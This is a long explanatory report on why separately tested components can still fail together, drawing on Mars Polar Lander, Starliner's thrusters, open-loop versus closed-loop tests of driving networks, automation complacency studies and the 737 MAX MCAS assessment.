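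Whether this was a pure interaction failure depends on which document is taken as the specification. The legs unfolded, and the sensors responded to a real jolt. The software met its own specification but broke a system requirement that someone had failed to copy into it. If the software's specification is the standard, premise C is false for this spacecraft, because it crashed even though every part met its specification. If the system requirement is the standard, the software had an ordinary fault, which a test of the software alone could have caught. The board likewise noted that a unit test would have found the problem if protection against false signals had been a written requirement.

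To write it down, someone had to see that the legs could affect the engines. A team of more than 50 senior engineers saw this before the landing. JPL had formed the team after losing another Mars spacecraft that September, and the team listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the team was satisfied. The team had identified the right hazard but relied on a description that did not match the code.

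### Starliner's thrusters in 2024

Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five of the small thrusters on its service module stopped working. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer move forward and had only limited control over its orientation. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA later returned the capsule to Earth without a crew.

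An independent team completed an investigation of Starliner in November 2025, and NASA released its report on 19 February 2026. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reproduces the report's list of probable direct causes. These include some of the oxidizer, the liquid that makes the fuel burn, turning to vapour before it reached the engines, Teflon valve seals deforming and restricting the flow, and the demand that the guidance software placed on the thrusters by commanding them to fire.

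These causes form a loop. Guidance software fires the thrusters, and repeated firing heats them. Larger engines nearby also supplied heat, according to New Space Economy, a blog on the space industry. As the oxidizer boils and the seals swell, less oxidizer flows and thrust falls. Fault-monitoring software then switches off the weak thrusters, leaving the guidance software fewer to use. Each program may be doing its job at every step. The investigators found that the astronauts' manual flying did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns.

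Ground tests in New Mexico showed how much the firing pattern mattered. In Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), the engineer who led the tests explains that his team added runs with longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat of the flight. The thrusters then lost thrust as they had in space. This separate test worked well once engineers knew from the flight which conditions to reproduce.

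The investigators concluded that Starliner's thrusters had operated outside the conditions they were qualified for. Tests before the flight had not covered those conditions adequately. The investigators blamed weak systems engineering at Boeing, which had also not supervised its subcontractors closely enough, and called for qualification tests that better represent a real mission. Neither The Space Review nor SpaceQ gives the qualified temperature range or the temperatures in flight. NASA, in consultation with Boeing, blacked out many details in the public report, particularly about why the thrusters failed and helium leaked. An outside reader therefore cannot judge how far the tests fell short.

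Starliner's thrusters faced conditions that their qualification had not covered. That is a failure of premise B, so Starliner is a poor example of premise C failing. But a coupling caused the failure, because the heat around a thruster depends on its neighbours and on how the guidance software commands it to fire. Someone who tests a single thruster has to get those facts from the people who design the rest of the spacecraft.

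The helium leaks on the same flight had a similar origin. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked, most probably because the oxidizer had degraded their seals, although some seals also fitted poorly. The design was supposed to keep the two fluids apart, and testing a seal only with helium would not have revealed damage from the oxidizer.

However, NASA and Boeing had already received warnings, so better tests would not have been enough. Before the first flight in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the investigations of those flights had often ended with a fix or an "unexplained anomaly" without finding the direct cause. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heat problem. According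 to The Space Review, the report names three root causes, none of them technical: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture at NASA that tolerated more risk because the agency wanted two companies able to carry its crews.

Starliner's two uncrewed flights tested the whole system and revealed that the thrusters could fail, but people decided to fly anyway. Mars Polar Lander's engineers, by contrast, did not know that they had a problem. NASA has classified Starliner's crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and said in February 2026 that work on the technical root cause was continuing. By June, work on the recommendations was still under way and the date of the next flight was unclear, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

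### Perrow on accidents that no part explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, he writes that designers add safeguards because they know nothing is perfect, but two or more small failures can occasionally combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat those safeguards. He held that two properties of a system determine how prone it is to such accidents.

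Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another outside the normal sequence of operation, whether or not the designers intended it, as when an unfolding leg shuts down an engine. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in a passage quoted in *When accidents are normal*, so a change in one immediately affects the other. In this report, "coupling" also includes looser connections. Once Mars Polar Lander's engines stopped at 40 metres, it had a little over two seconds before it hit the ground, and no correction was possible. Starliner's approach to the station was more loosely coupled, so people had time to recover four thrusters.

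Perrow thought that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents, however carefully people run it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, and he accepted that they might be very rare.

*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, from the RVS research group in Bielefeld, points out that the interface between two components can itself be considered a part of the system, so an accident that Perrow would attribute to interactions might be the failure of a part after all. Mars Polar Lander supports this criticism. The sentence missing from its software specification belonged to the interface between the legs and the software, and that interface was plainly defective. But calling the interface a part does not make it any easier to test. Engineers can test an interface as a part only if they know that it exists, and the people who tested the legs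 apparently did not know that the software would retain what the sensors registered.

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is more doubtful. He gave no accident rate, so a long period without accidents cannot refute it. He also accepted that people can reduce both properties, and thought that better organisation and technology had done so in air traffic control. An extra line of code in the next Mars lander removed one dangerous interaction, and engineers who know about a coupling can often do the same. Perrow's two properties are more useful for identifying where separate tests are least reliable than for predicting that a particular machine will fail.

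### Leveson on where safety belongs

Perrow's accidents begin with failures, even if small ones, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen without any. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is an emergent property, which arises from the way components interact and which no component has on its own. A component can, however, be reliable on its own if it meets its specification. A system can therefore be unsafe even if all its components are reliable. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, where she treats both the legs and the software as having worked as specified.

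Testing the shuttle's brake on its own can establish how much force it produces, but not whether that force is safe. That depends on the vehicle's weight and speed, the delay before the brake engages and the distance to the pedestrian, none of which is a property of the brake.

Leveson concludes that safety is a matter of control. Designers should work out what the system must never do, such as stop its engines before it reaches the ground, and make sure something enforces each of these constraints. On this view, accidents happen when enforcement is missing or inadequate, whether or not a component has broken. In *Beyond Normal Accidents*, Leveson, Karen Marais and Nicolas Dulac offer a systems approach of this kind as an alternative to Perrow's theory and to its main rival, which holds that well-run organisations can keep even hazardous technology safe. Engineers can also use the approach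 to analyse hazards and choose tests before anything has gone wrong.

Her argument gives good reason to doubt premise C, but it can be stretched to cover any accident, because an investigator can always name a constraint that somebody should have enforced. For example, a burst brake pipe can accurately be described as a failure to enforce the constraint that pipes must not burst, but a pressure test of the pipe would still have prevented the accident. Component tests remain valuable for hazards that come mainly from one component, and an engineer cannot identify those hazards just from the claim that safety belongs to the system.

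Engineers must also decide where the system ends, because a test needs a boundary. Leveson includes managers and regulators in the system, and Starliner is a strong case for doing so, since the warnings about its thrusters reached people who then accepted the risk. Engineers can test legs, sensors, software and operators together, but they cannot reproduce the agency's wish for a second supplier in a test. Investigators had to rely on interviews for that part of the system, and they conducted 66 after the flight.

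## How small errors build up when a system acts on its own output

Premise B is that the test inputs cover what a part will receive in service. Engineers could have worked out the inputs for Ariane 5's inertial unit before the flight from the rocket's planned trajectory. They cannot do this for a part whose inputs depend on its own earlier outputs, such as a program that steers a car by camera. Testers could list the images the program will receive only if they already knew how it drives, which is what they are trying to find out.

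### Why recordings leave out a program's own mistakes

Many driving programs are neural networks that developers train to imitate recordings of human drivers. The developers then test the network on other recordings, commonly scoring it by displacement error, the average distance between the network's planned path and the path the human drove. In this open-loop test, every image comes from a position where a competent driver put the car, so a network that would have drifted towards the kerb is never tested on the view from beside it.

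Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a driving network that strays from the human driver's behaviour can reach situations that were rare in its training data. Its errors can then compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Tests on recorded drives miss this problem because situations missing from the training data are usually missing from the test data too.

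In a simple worst case, a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in familiar situations, but after its first error it gets every later decision wrong. On a ten-second recording, the next image always comes from the human's path, so an error doesn't affect later decisions, and the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. If the network drives for those ten seconds, an error on the fifth decision makes the remaining 95 wrong too, and the expected number is about 4.9. Over twenty seconds, the expected number is 0.2 on the recording and 18.8 when the network drives. In general, with an error rate of ε and T decisions, the expected number of errors is εT on a recording and, as long as εT is small, roughly εT²/2 when the network drives.

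Real networks recover from many of their errors, so they do better than this. But a recorded test doesn't measure how well they recover, because the car in the recording stays on course whatever the network outputs.

Developers have known about this weakness for years, and Guan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce it in training. One is to shift the car off its path artificially in the training data and train the network to return. The other, data aggregation, adds corrective examples from outside the original demonstrations, such as situations that resulted from the network's own driving. Testers could add the same material to a test set, but the set would still contain only deviations that somebody chose or that an earlier version of the network produced, and a retrained network may make different mistakes.

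### Half a degree

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along a straight road. One module estimates the car's heading (the direction it points) and passes its test if the average error is below 1 degree. Its estimates are all wrong by 0.5 degrees, so it passes.

If the error is always to the same side and nothing corrects it, the car points 0.5 degrees away from the lane's direction while the software treats the car as straight. At 20 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 20 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.17 metres per second. With 0.9 metres between the car and the edge of its lane, it crosses the line after about five seconds.

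Now suppose the errors are the same size but switch between left and right ten times a second. The car moves less than 2 centimetres one way, then back, and stays in its lane. The module's average error is the same as before. An average in which left and right errors cancel would distinguish these two cases, but it would fail on a third, in which the error switches sides only every ten seconds.

| Pattern of error | Average size | Average if left and right cancel | Greatest drift in 20 seconds |
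|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the same side | 0.5° | 0.5° | 3.5 m |
| Switches every 0.1 seconds | 0.5° | 0° | 0.02 m |
| Switches every 10 seconds | 0.5° | 0° | 1.7 m |

The order of the errors decides what happens to the car, and neither average records it.

Most real cars also measure their position in the lane and steer back towards the middle. The steering software described earlier steered the car back at a speed of K times its distance x from the middle. If the delays are short enough to ignore, the car's sideways speed is 0.17 − Kx, and the car stops drifting at x = 0.17/K. With K = 4 per second, it settles about 4 centimetres from the middle, and the heading error hardly matters. With K = 0.1 per second, it would settle at 1.7 metres, so it still leaves its lane, after about seven seconds instead of five.

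A loop can therefore shrink an error as well as build it up. The steering software determines which happens, so testing the heading module alone cannot show whether a half-degree error is safe. A very large K does not solve the problem, because delays in the loop then make the car weave.

### Steering networks that passed and then left the lane

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment that compared the two kinds of test directly. It used two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, which turn images from a front camera into a steering angle. Both came from a 2016 competition run by the online-teaching company Udacity and are much simpler than current driving programs.

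The researchers created 50 scenarios in a driving simulator. In the open-loop (offline) test, a simulated car followed the road without the network's help. The network received images from the car, and the researchers compared the network's steering angles with the correct ones. In the closed-loop (online) test, the network steered the car. Both tests used images from the same simulator, so a difference between real and simulated images cannot explain why the results differed.

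A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of its lane. The two results disagreed in 44 per cent of scenarios for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the network passed offline and failed online.

In a larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

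| Network | Passed offline | Of those, failed online | Failed offline | Of those, failed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

In a scenario much like the half-degree example, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane.

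Failing a test offline reliably predicted failing it online. The networks failed 76 tests offline and also failed 74 of them online, and the two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads. Passing offline was very weak evidence that a network would pass online. The networks failed 77 per cent of the online tests that they had passed offline, compared with 83 per cent of all online tests.

These figures depend partly on the pass marks. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because a car travelling at 30 km/h at that angle to its lane drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, their cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. That was the slowest speed for normal roads in their scenarios, and a faster car would drift a metre sooner. A stricter mark would have turned some offline passes into failures, but they report that halving it changed the counts and still left the offline test more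 optimistic.

A more serious limitation is that the networks failed five times out of six. Their developers had trained them on one video from a real car, and the scenarios included snow and fog. Results from such networks are weak evidence about a program that drives well almost all the time.

The 2021 study also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough. The researchers simulated more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and searched for rules that predicted when the offline and online results would agree. Their best rule was right 71 per cent of the time, and rules for one network did not work for another. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed in about 95 per cent of scenarios, while Chauffeur's agreed slightly more often than not, because Chauffeur was poor at curves in both tests.

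### Smaller predictors that drove as well

Steering networks of this kind convert images directly into commands. Many driving systems instead have a separate prediction module, as the shuttle does. Developers compete to make these modules more accurate, and the top 100 entries on one public leaderboard differ by less than 15 centimetres of error. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) asked in *Closing the Loop* whether such gains in accuracy improve driving.

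They took three learned predictors, MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, and made a smaller version of each. They also included an "oracle" that returned exactly what the other road users went on to do. They connected each predictor to two planners in turn. The simpler planner acts only on the most probable forecast. The contingency planner keeps several plans ready for different things other road users might do.

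Every combination drove through 50 scenes from real traffic recordings, each 15 seconds long. The researchers chose scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a scene scored 0 if the car caused a collision or left the drivable area. In the table, forecast error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions after six seconds, counting only the best of six guesses. It was measured on recordings like those used in training.

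| Predictor | Forecast error | Simpler planner: score (collisions) | Contingency planner: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 (6) | 0.881 (1) |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 0.697 (6) | 0.818 (4) |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 0.697 (8) | 0.850 (1) |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 0.654 (7) | 0.837 (3) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 m | 0.693 (5) | 0.836 (2) |
| Autobot | 1.27 m | 0.585 (7) | 0.790 (4) |
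| Autobot-Mini | 3.20 m | 0.580 (7) | 0.805 (2) |

Wayformer made the most accurate forecasts of the learned predictors but did not produce the best driving with either planner. MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) than MTR, yet it scored higher with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues overstate this result when they write that MTR-Mini consistently outperformed the larger model, because the two tied with the simpler planner, where MTR-Mini caused two more collisions. With only 50 scenes, even a difference of one collision against four could easily be chance. These results show no clear benefit from the larger model's extra accuracy.

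Accuracy still mattered in other comparisons. The oracle scored highest with both planners. A crude predictor that only extrapolated each road user's current motion matched MTR's score with the simpler planner, though it had nine collisions. With the contingency planner, it scored well below every learned predictor. So the value of a good forecast depends on whether the planner can use it. The simpler planner caused six collisions even with perfect forecasts, so better prediction could not have prevented them.

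The experiment also measured how much forecasts change from one moment to the next, which the usual accuracy tests leave out. In a prediction competition, a model makes one forecast per road user in each scene, but a moving car needs new forecasts many times a second. Autobot's forecasts changed roughly twice as much as those of MTR or Wayformer. With the simpler planner, the two versions of Autobot had the lowest scores, and the researchers suggest that the planner kept changing its plan, which made the car drive jerkily. In the half-degree example, rapid switching was harmless because the errors cancelled in the car's motion, but the same kind of error can cause problems when a planner reacts to every switch.

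These tests closed the loop only partly, because the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. A predictor's mistakes could therefore change its next input only by changing how the car moved. MTR's average forecast error rose from 0.60 to 0.94 metres when it made forecasts during the simulated drives. But the researchers had picked those scenes for their difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the loop.

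### An open-loop score that ranked planners well

Displacement error is a crude measure, and a better open-loop test might predict driving much more accurately. Guan and colleagues give several reasons why the two kinds of test disagree, and better scoring can address some of them. For instance, displacement error penalises a safe path for differing from the human's, and it does not account for whether the path breaks traffic rules. Better scoring cannot fix other causes, such as other traffic not reacting to the vehicle.

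NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark from 2024, corrects much of what scoring can correct. It takes the path that a planner proposes for the next four seconds, moves a simulated car along it through recorded traffic, and calculates

score = C × R × (5T + 2F + 5P) / 12

Here C falls if the car causes a collision, and R falls if it leaves the drivable area. T measures how far the car stays from an imminent collision, F measures comfort, and P measures progress along the route. C and R multiply the rest of the score, so a bad enough violation reduces the score to zero even if the ride is smooth.

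*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The researchers collected published results for planners that other teams had tried on both benchmarks, and ran no new tests themselves.

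They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the planners in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A low displacement error is good, so a useful displacement measure should have a correlation close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, which is not statistically significant, but the seven pairs of results they print give about −0.14, which is even weaker. UniAD, the planner with the lowest displacement error, had the second-worst driving score.

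The NAVSIM score agreed with the driving score far better. Across eight planners the rank correlation was 0.90, which would be very unlikely if the two scores were unrelated. The NAVSIM score put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the right order.

This is evidence for well-designed separate tests. The score comes from recordings, where other traffic doesn't react to the planner, yet it ranked the planners in largely the same order as a test that included both reactions and accumulating errors. A team with twenty candidate planners could reasonably use it to discard the worst before running hours of closed-loop simulation on each of the rest.

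Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures had a regular relationship as developers gave one family of models more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different families. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Felipe Codevilla and others, who found only a weak correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results but strengthened it by adding images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side. Those images may have helped by resembling what a car's camera records after the car has begun to turn off course.

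### What a good ranking leaves out

With only eight planners, a standard approximation puts the plausible range for the true correlation at roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ in their cameras, networks and training data, so several things could have produced the agreement. Most of the published driving scores come from single runs, and repeated runs of the same planner differ by about 5 points out of 100. Two of the eight, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, are 2.3 points apart, so another run might well reverse their order.

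The largest reversal involves a planner called SafeDrive, which was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping clear of imminent collisions. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they state that the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately, which makes this explanation doubtful.

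They suggest a more general cause for such differences, which they call the snowball effect. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing on NAVSIM. On a longer drive, the same slowness can make it miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time. Their data fit this explanation but do not establish it. A four-second test would also miss the lane departure in the half-degree example. After four seconds, the drifting car is 0.7 metres off course, still within its 0.9-metre margin, and it leaves its lane about a second later.

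The driving score also comes from simulation, so a correlation of 0.90 between the two computer tests does not show how well either predicts driving on a real road.

Even more important for safety, ranking planners is a different task from finding rare, dangerous failures. When Wang and colleagues used NAVSIM's collision measure alone, its rank correlation with the driving score was only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it, so it barely separated them. A simpler formula that used only road-keeping and progress gave the same correlation of 0.90, so an open-loop score can evidently rank planners well without measuring collisions.

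Suppose two planners are identical except that one hits a vehicle once in every thousand routes. That collision multiplies its score for the route by 0.6, a loss of at most 40 points, which lowers its average by at most 0.04 points. This difference is too small to detect when scores vary by 5 points between runs. A single run of 220 routes also has only about a 20 per cent chance of including one of these collisions. Even close agreement with such a test therefore provides no evidence about failures this rare.

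Guan and colleagues treat NAVSIM's score as a proxy for closed-loop interaction, not a replacement for it. They recommend that developers support any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. These tests have different weaknesses, since recorded traffic can't react to the planner and the simulator's images are artificial.

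### Parts whose output does not come back

Open-loop testing can still be adequate for a part whose output does not affect its later inputs. If the shuttle had a program that counted passengers for the company's records, an error in one count would not affect the next image, so a test on recorded images could be enough. The images would still need to resemble those in service, but the testers could collect them without knowing anything about the program's mistakes.

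A network that only warns the driver can still affect its own input, because a driver who hears the warning and turns the wheel changes what the camera records next. Ul Haq and colleagues argue that offline testing would be sufficient for such a network because its output does not control the car, but this holds only if the driver ignores the warning.

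## How operators and automation change each other's behaviour

Like the driver who responds to a warning, the operator of an autonomous system is in a feedback loop with the software. The machine's past behaviour affects how closely she watches it, and her response affects what it does next. Premise D, that operators act as the tests assume regardless of how the machine behaves, leaves out the machine's effect on the operator. The cases below involve one operator or crew with one machine. Remote operators who serve several vehicles at once face further difficulties.

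### How operators lose track of a machine

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about what the automation is set to do. Suppose that in one mode the shuttle waits for approval before going around an obstacle, and in another it goes around as soon as the lane is clear. An operator who thinks the shuttle is waiting for approval may still be studying the video when it pulls out.

Dempsey and colleagues describe a similar case in a training simulation of Starliner's undocking and landing. Because of a failure, one step in the capsule's automated sequence would not have worked correctly, so the flight controllers reasonably switched it off. They did not realise that this step also held the condition that made the sequence wait. Following its rules, the software ran straight through the next commands and began preparing the capsule for re-entry too early. The controllers had to reverse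 the changes by hand.

An operator loses situation awareness when she no longer has an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. She may know which mode the shuttle is in but not have noticed the cyclist beside it.

Complacency is a decline in performance that comes from monitoring an automated system too little, a definition that follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator whose last thousand checks found nothing wrong has some reason to turn her attention elsewhere, so a complacent operator need not be lazy.

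Operators can also trust a machine too little. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an air traffic controller whose software recommends a landing order that he cannot understand in the time available. He might accept it anyway, which they call misuse. After several such recommendations he might start to ignore the software altogether, which they call disuse. The paper offers a method of analysis and no experimental data, but its example shows that a test operator's behaviour is hard to script, because the same fault in the machine can lead people to accept its recommendations or to ignore them.

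### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves people with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate. In the systems she wrote about, mainly industrial plants but also some aircraft, these tasks were usually to watch the automatic system and take control when it failed. She argued that automation itself makes people worse at both.

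Taking control requires manual skill, which fades without practice. When experienced operators move a plant from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target, much as the shuttle weaves when its steering reacts too late. An experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic system may perform like an inexperienced one when she takes over. If the readings then look strange, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged a correction. Something has usually gone wrong before she takes over, which makes the plant harder to control.

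An operator who takes over from automation also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

Operators also find it hard to monitor automation, because very little happens most of the time. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in such conditions. Systems therefore need alarms to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers without taking them in. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can,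 nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. But training can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and it applies more strongly to some machines than others. She recommended that a machine stop automatically if it can do so safely and cheaply, and a slow shuttle can often stop where an aircraft cannot. An operator also has more to look at on a street than on a panel of steady dials. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought designers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they could not, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable,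 they should not build the system.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her idea to the main tools for dealing with human error. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation can each increase the problem they are meant to reduce.

### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency directly in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges for faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

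Volunteers with the constant system caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changing system caught about four-fifths. But when the researchers took away the other two tasks, people caught nearly all the missed faults with either system. The volunteers could therefore still monitor reliable automation, but when they had other work, they seem to have moved their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves. The automatic system missed faults far more often than anyone would accept in a vehicle, so the figures do not apply directly to a machine that fails once in a thousand hazards.

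*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 review by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to nearly twenty. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the car alerted them by sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

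That last result means that repeating the takeover with the same person in a test is likely to produce times that are too short. The volunteer has just practised a takeover and knows that another may come, unlike an operator on her seventieth uneventful trip. Takeover time also measures only when the driver starts to act, and is a poor guide to how well she then drives.

### Why the two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

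Suppose the shuttle misses 1 hazard in 1,000, and a person tested alone misses 1 in 100. If the two are independent, both miss the same hazard 1 time in 100,000. A manufacturer could get both figures from separate tests and multiply them, but the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine has missed)

Testing the person separately measures how often someone who is alert and expects hazards misses one, so it does not measure the last term. If a long period of reliable running makes the operator miss 30 per cent of the machine's failures, the result is 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times what the manufacturer calculated.

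The operator is still useful in this example, because 10 hazards in 10,000 would get through without her. But she catches 70 per cent of the machine's failures, not the 99 per cent the manufacturer expected.

The operator and the automation can also fail together without complacency, because some hazards are hard for both to detect. Suppose 1 hazard in 100 is a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. The machine misses 9 per cent of these pedestrians and 1 in 10,000 of all other hazards, or about 1 in 1,000 overall. The person misses half of these pedestrians and 1 in 200 of the other hazards, or about 1 in 100 overall. Both therefore miss the same hazard in about 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.5 of cases, or 4.5 in 10,000, even though the person is as attentive as she was when tested alone.

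Testers can find this problem with separate tests by showing the machine and the person the same hazards and comparing which ones each missed. Complacency develops only while the person works with the machine, so separate tests cannot reveal it.

Measuring complacency takes a long time. A machine that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 must encounter about 30,000 hazards to give the operator 30 chances to catch a failure. Testers could save time by making the machine fail more often, but this would change the behaviour they are trying to measure, because operators who see frequent failures are likely to watch more closely. Bainbridge also warned that people stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been raised artificially.

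### Boeing 737 MAX: real pilots and a simplified fault

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Pilots fly the 737 MAX, so it is not an autonomous system, but one of its automatic functions could move part of the tail without their command. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed this function.

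The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it.

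Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they did, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. A faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to move the stabilizer again after each correction by the pilots.

Boeing's engineers had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not, and classified it as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". They did so partly because they assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column. If the stabilizer kept moving, they assumed the pilots would treat the problem as a runaway stabilizer. The procedure for that included setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the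 stabilizer, and then adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the stabilizer's control wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set off MCAS, so the pilots did not get the other warnings such a sensor causes.

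On both accident flights, the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated around take-off. The pilots also received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's tests used real pilots, but the engineers simulated only the fault's effect on the tail, without these warnings.

The NTSB compared three flights on which a sensor gave a false reading:

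- On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error. The pilots countered several movements before they noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain set the cutout switches, turned them back to normal, saw the problem return, and cut the motor out again. They flew the rest of the way by adjusting the stabilizer manually.
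- On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The crew countered each push, but not fully for the last few.
- On flight 302, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently set them soon after the second push. The aircraft was still badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

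None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The NTSB's report does not prove that the alerts caused the crews to respond differently from what Boeing had assumed. That would require comparing pilots who faced all the alerts with similar pilots who faced only the moving stabilizer. The board was also working from preliminary findings, and its chairman said in an NTSB statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

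In its defence, Boeing told the NTSB that the test examined how pilots respond to unwanted MCAS activation, whatever the cause. The company used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The assumption about pilots was therefore a weakness of the whole certification process. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on all large airliners, not just the 737 MAX.

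### The Uber test car in Tempe

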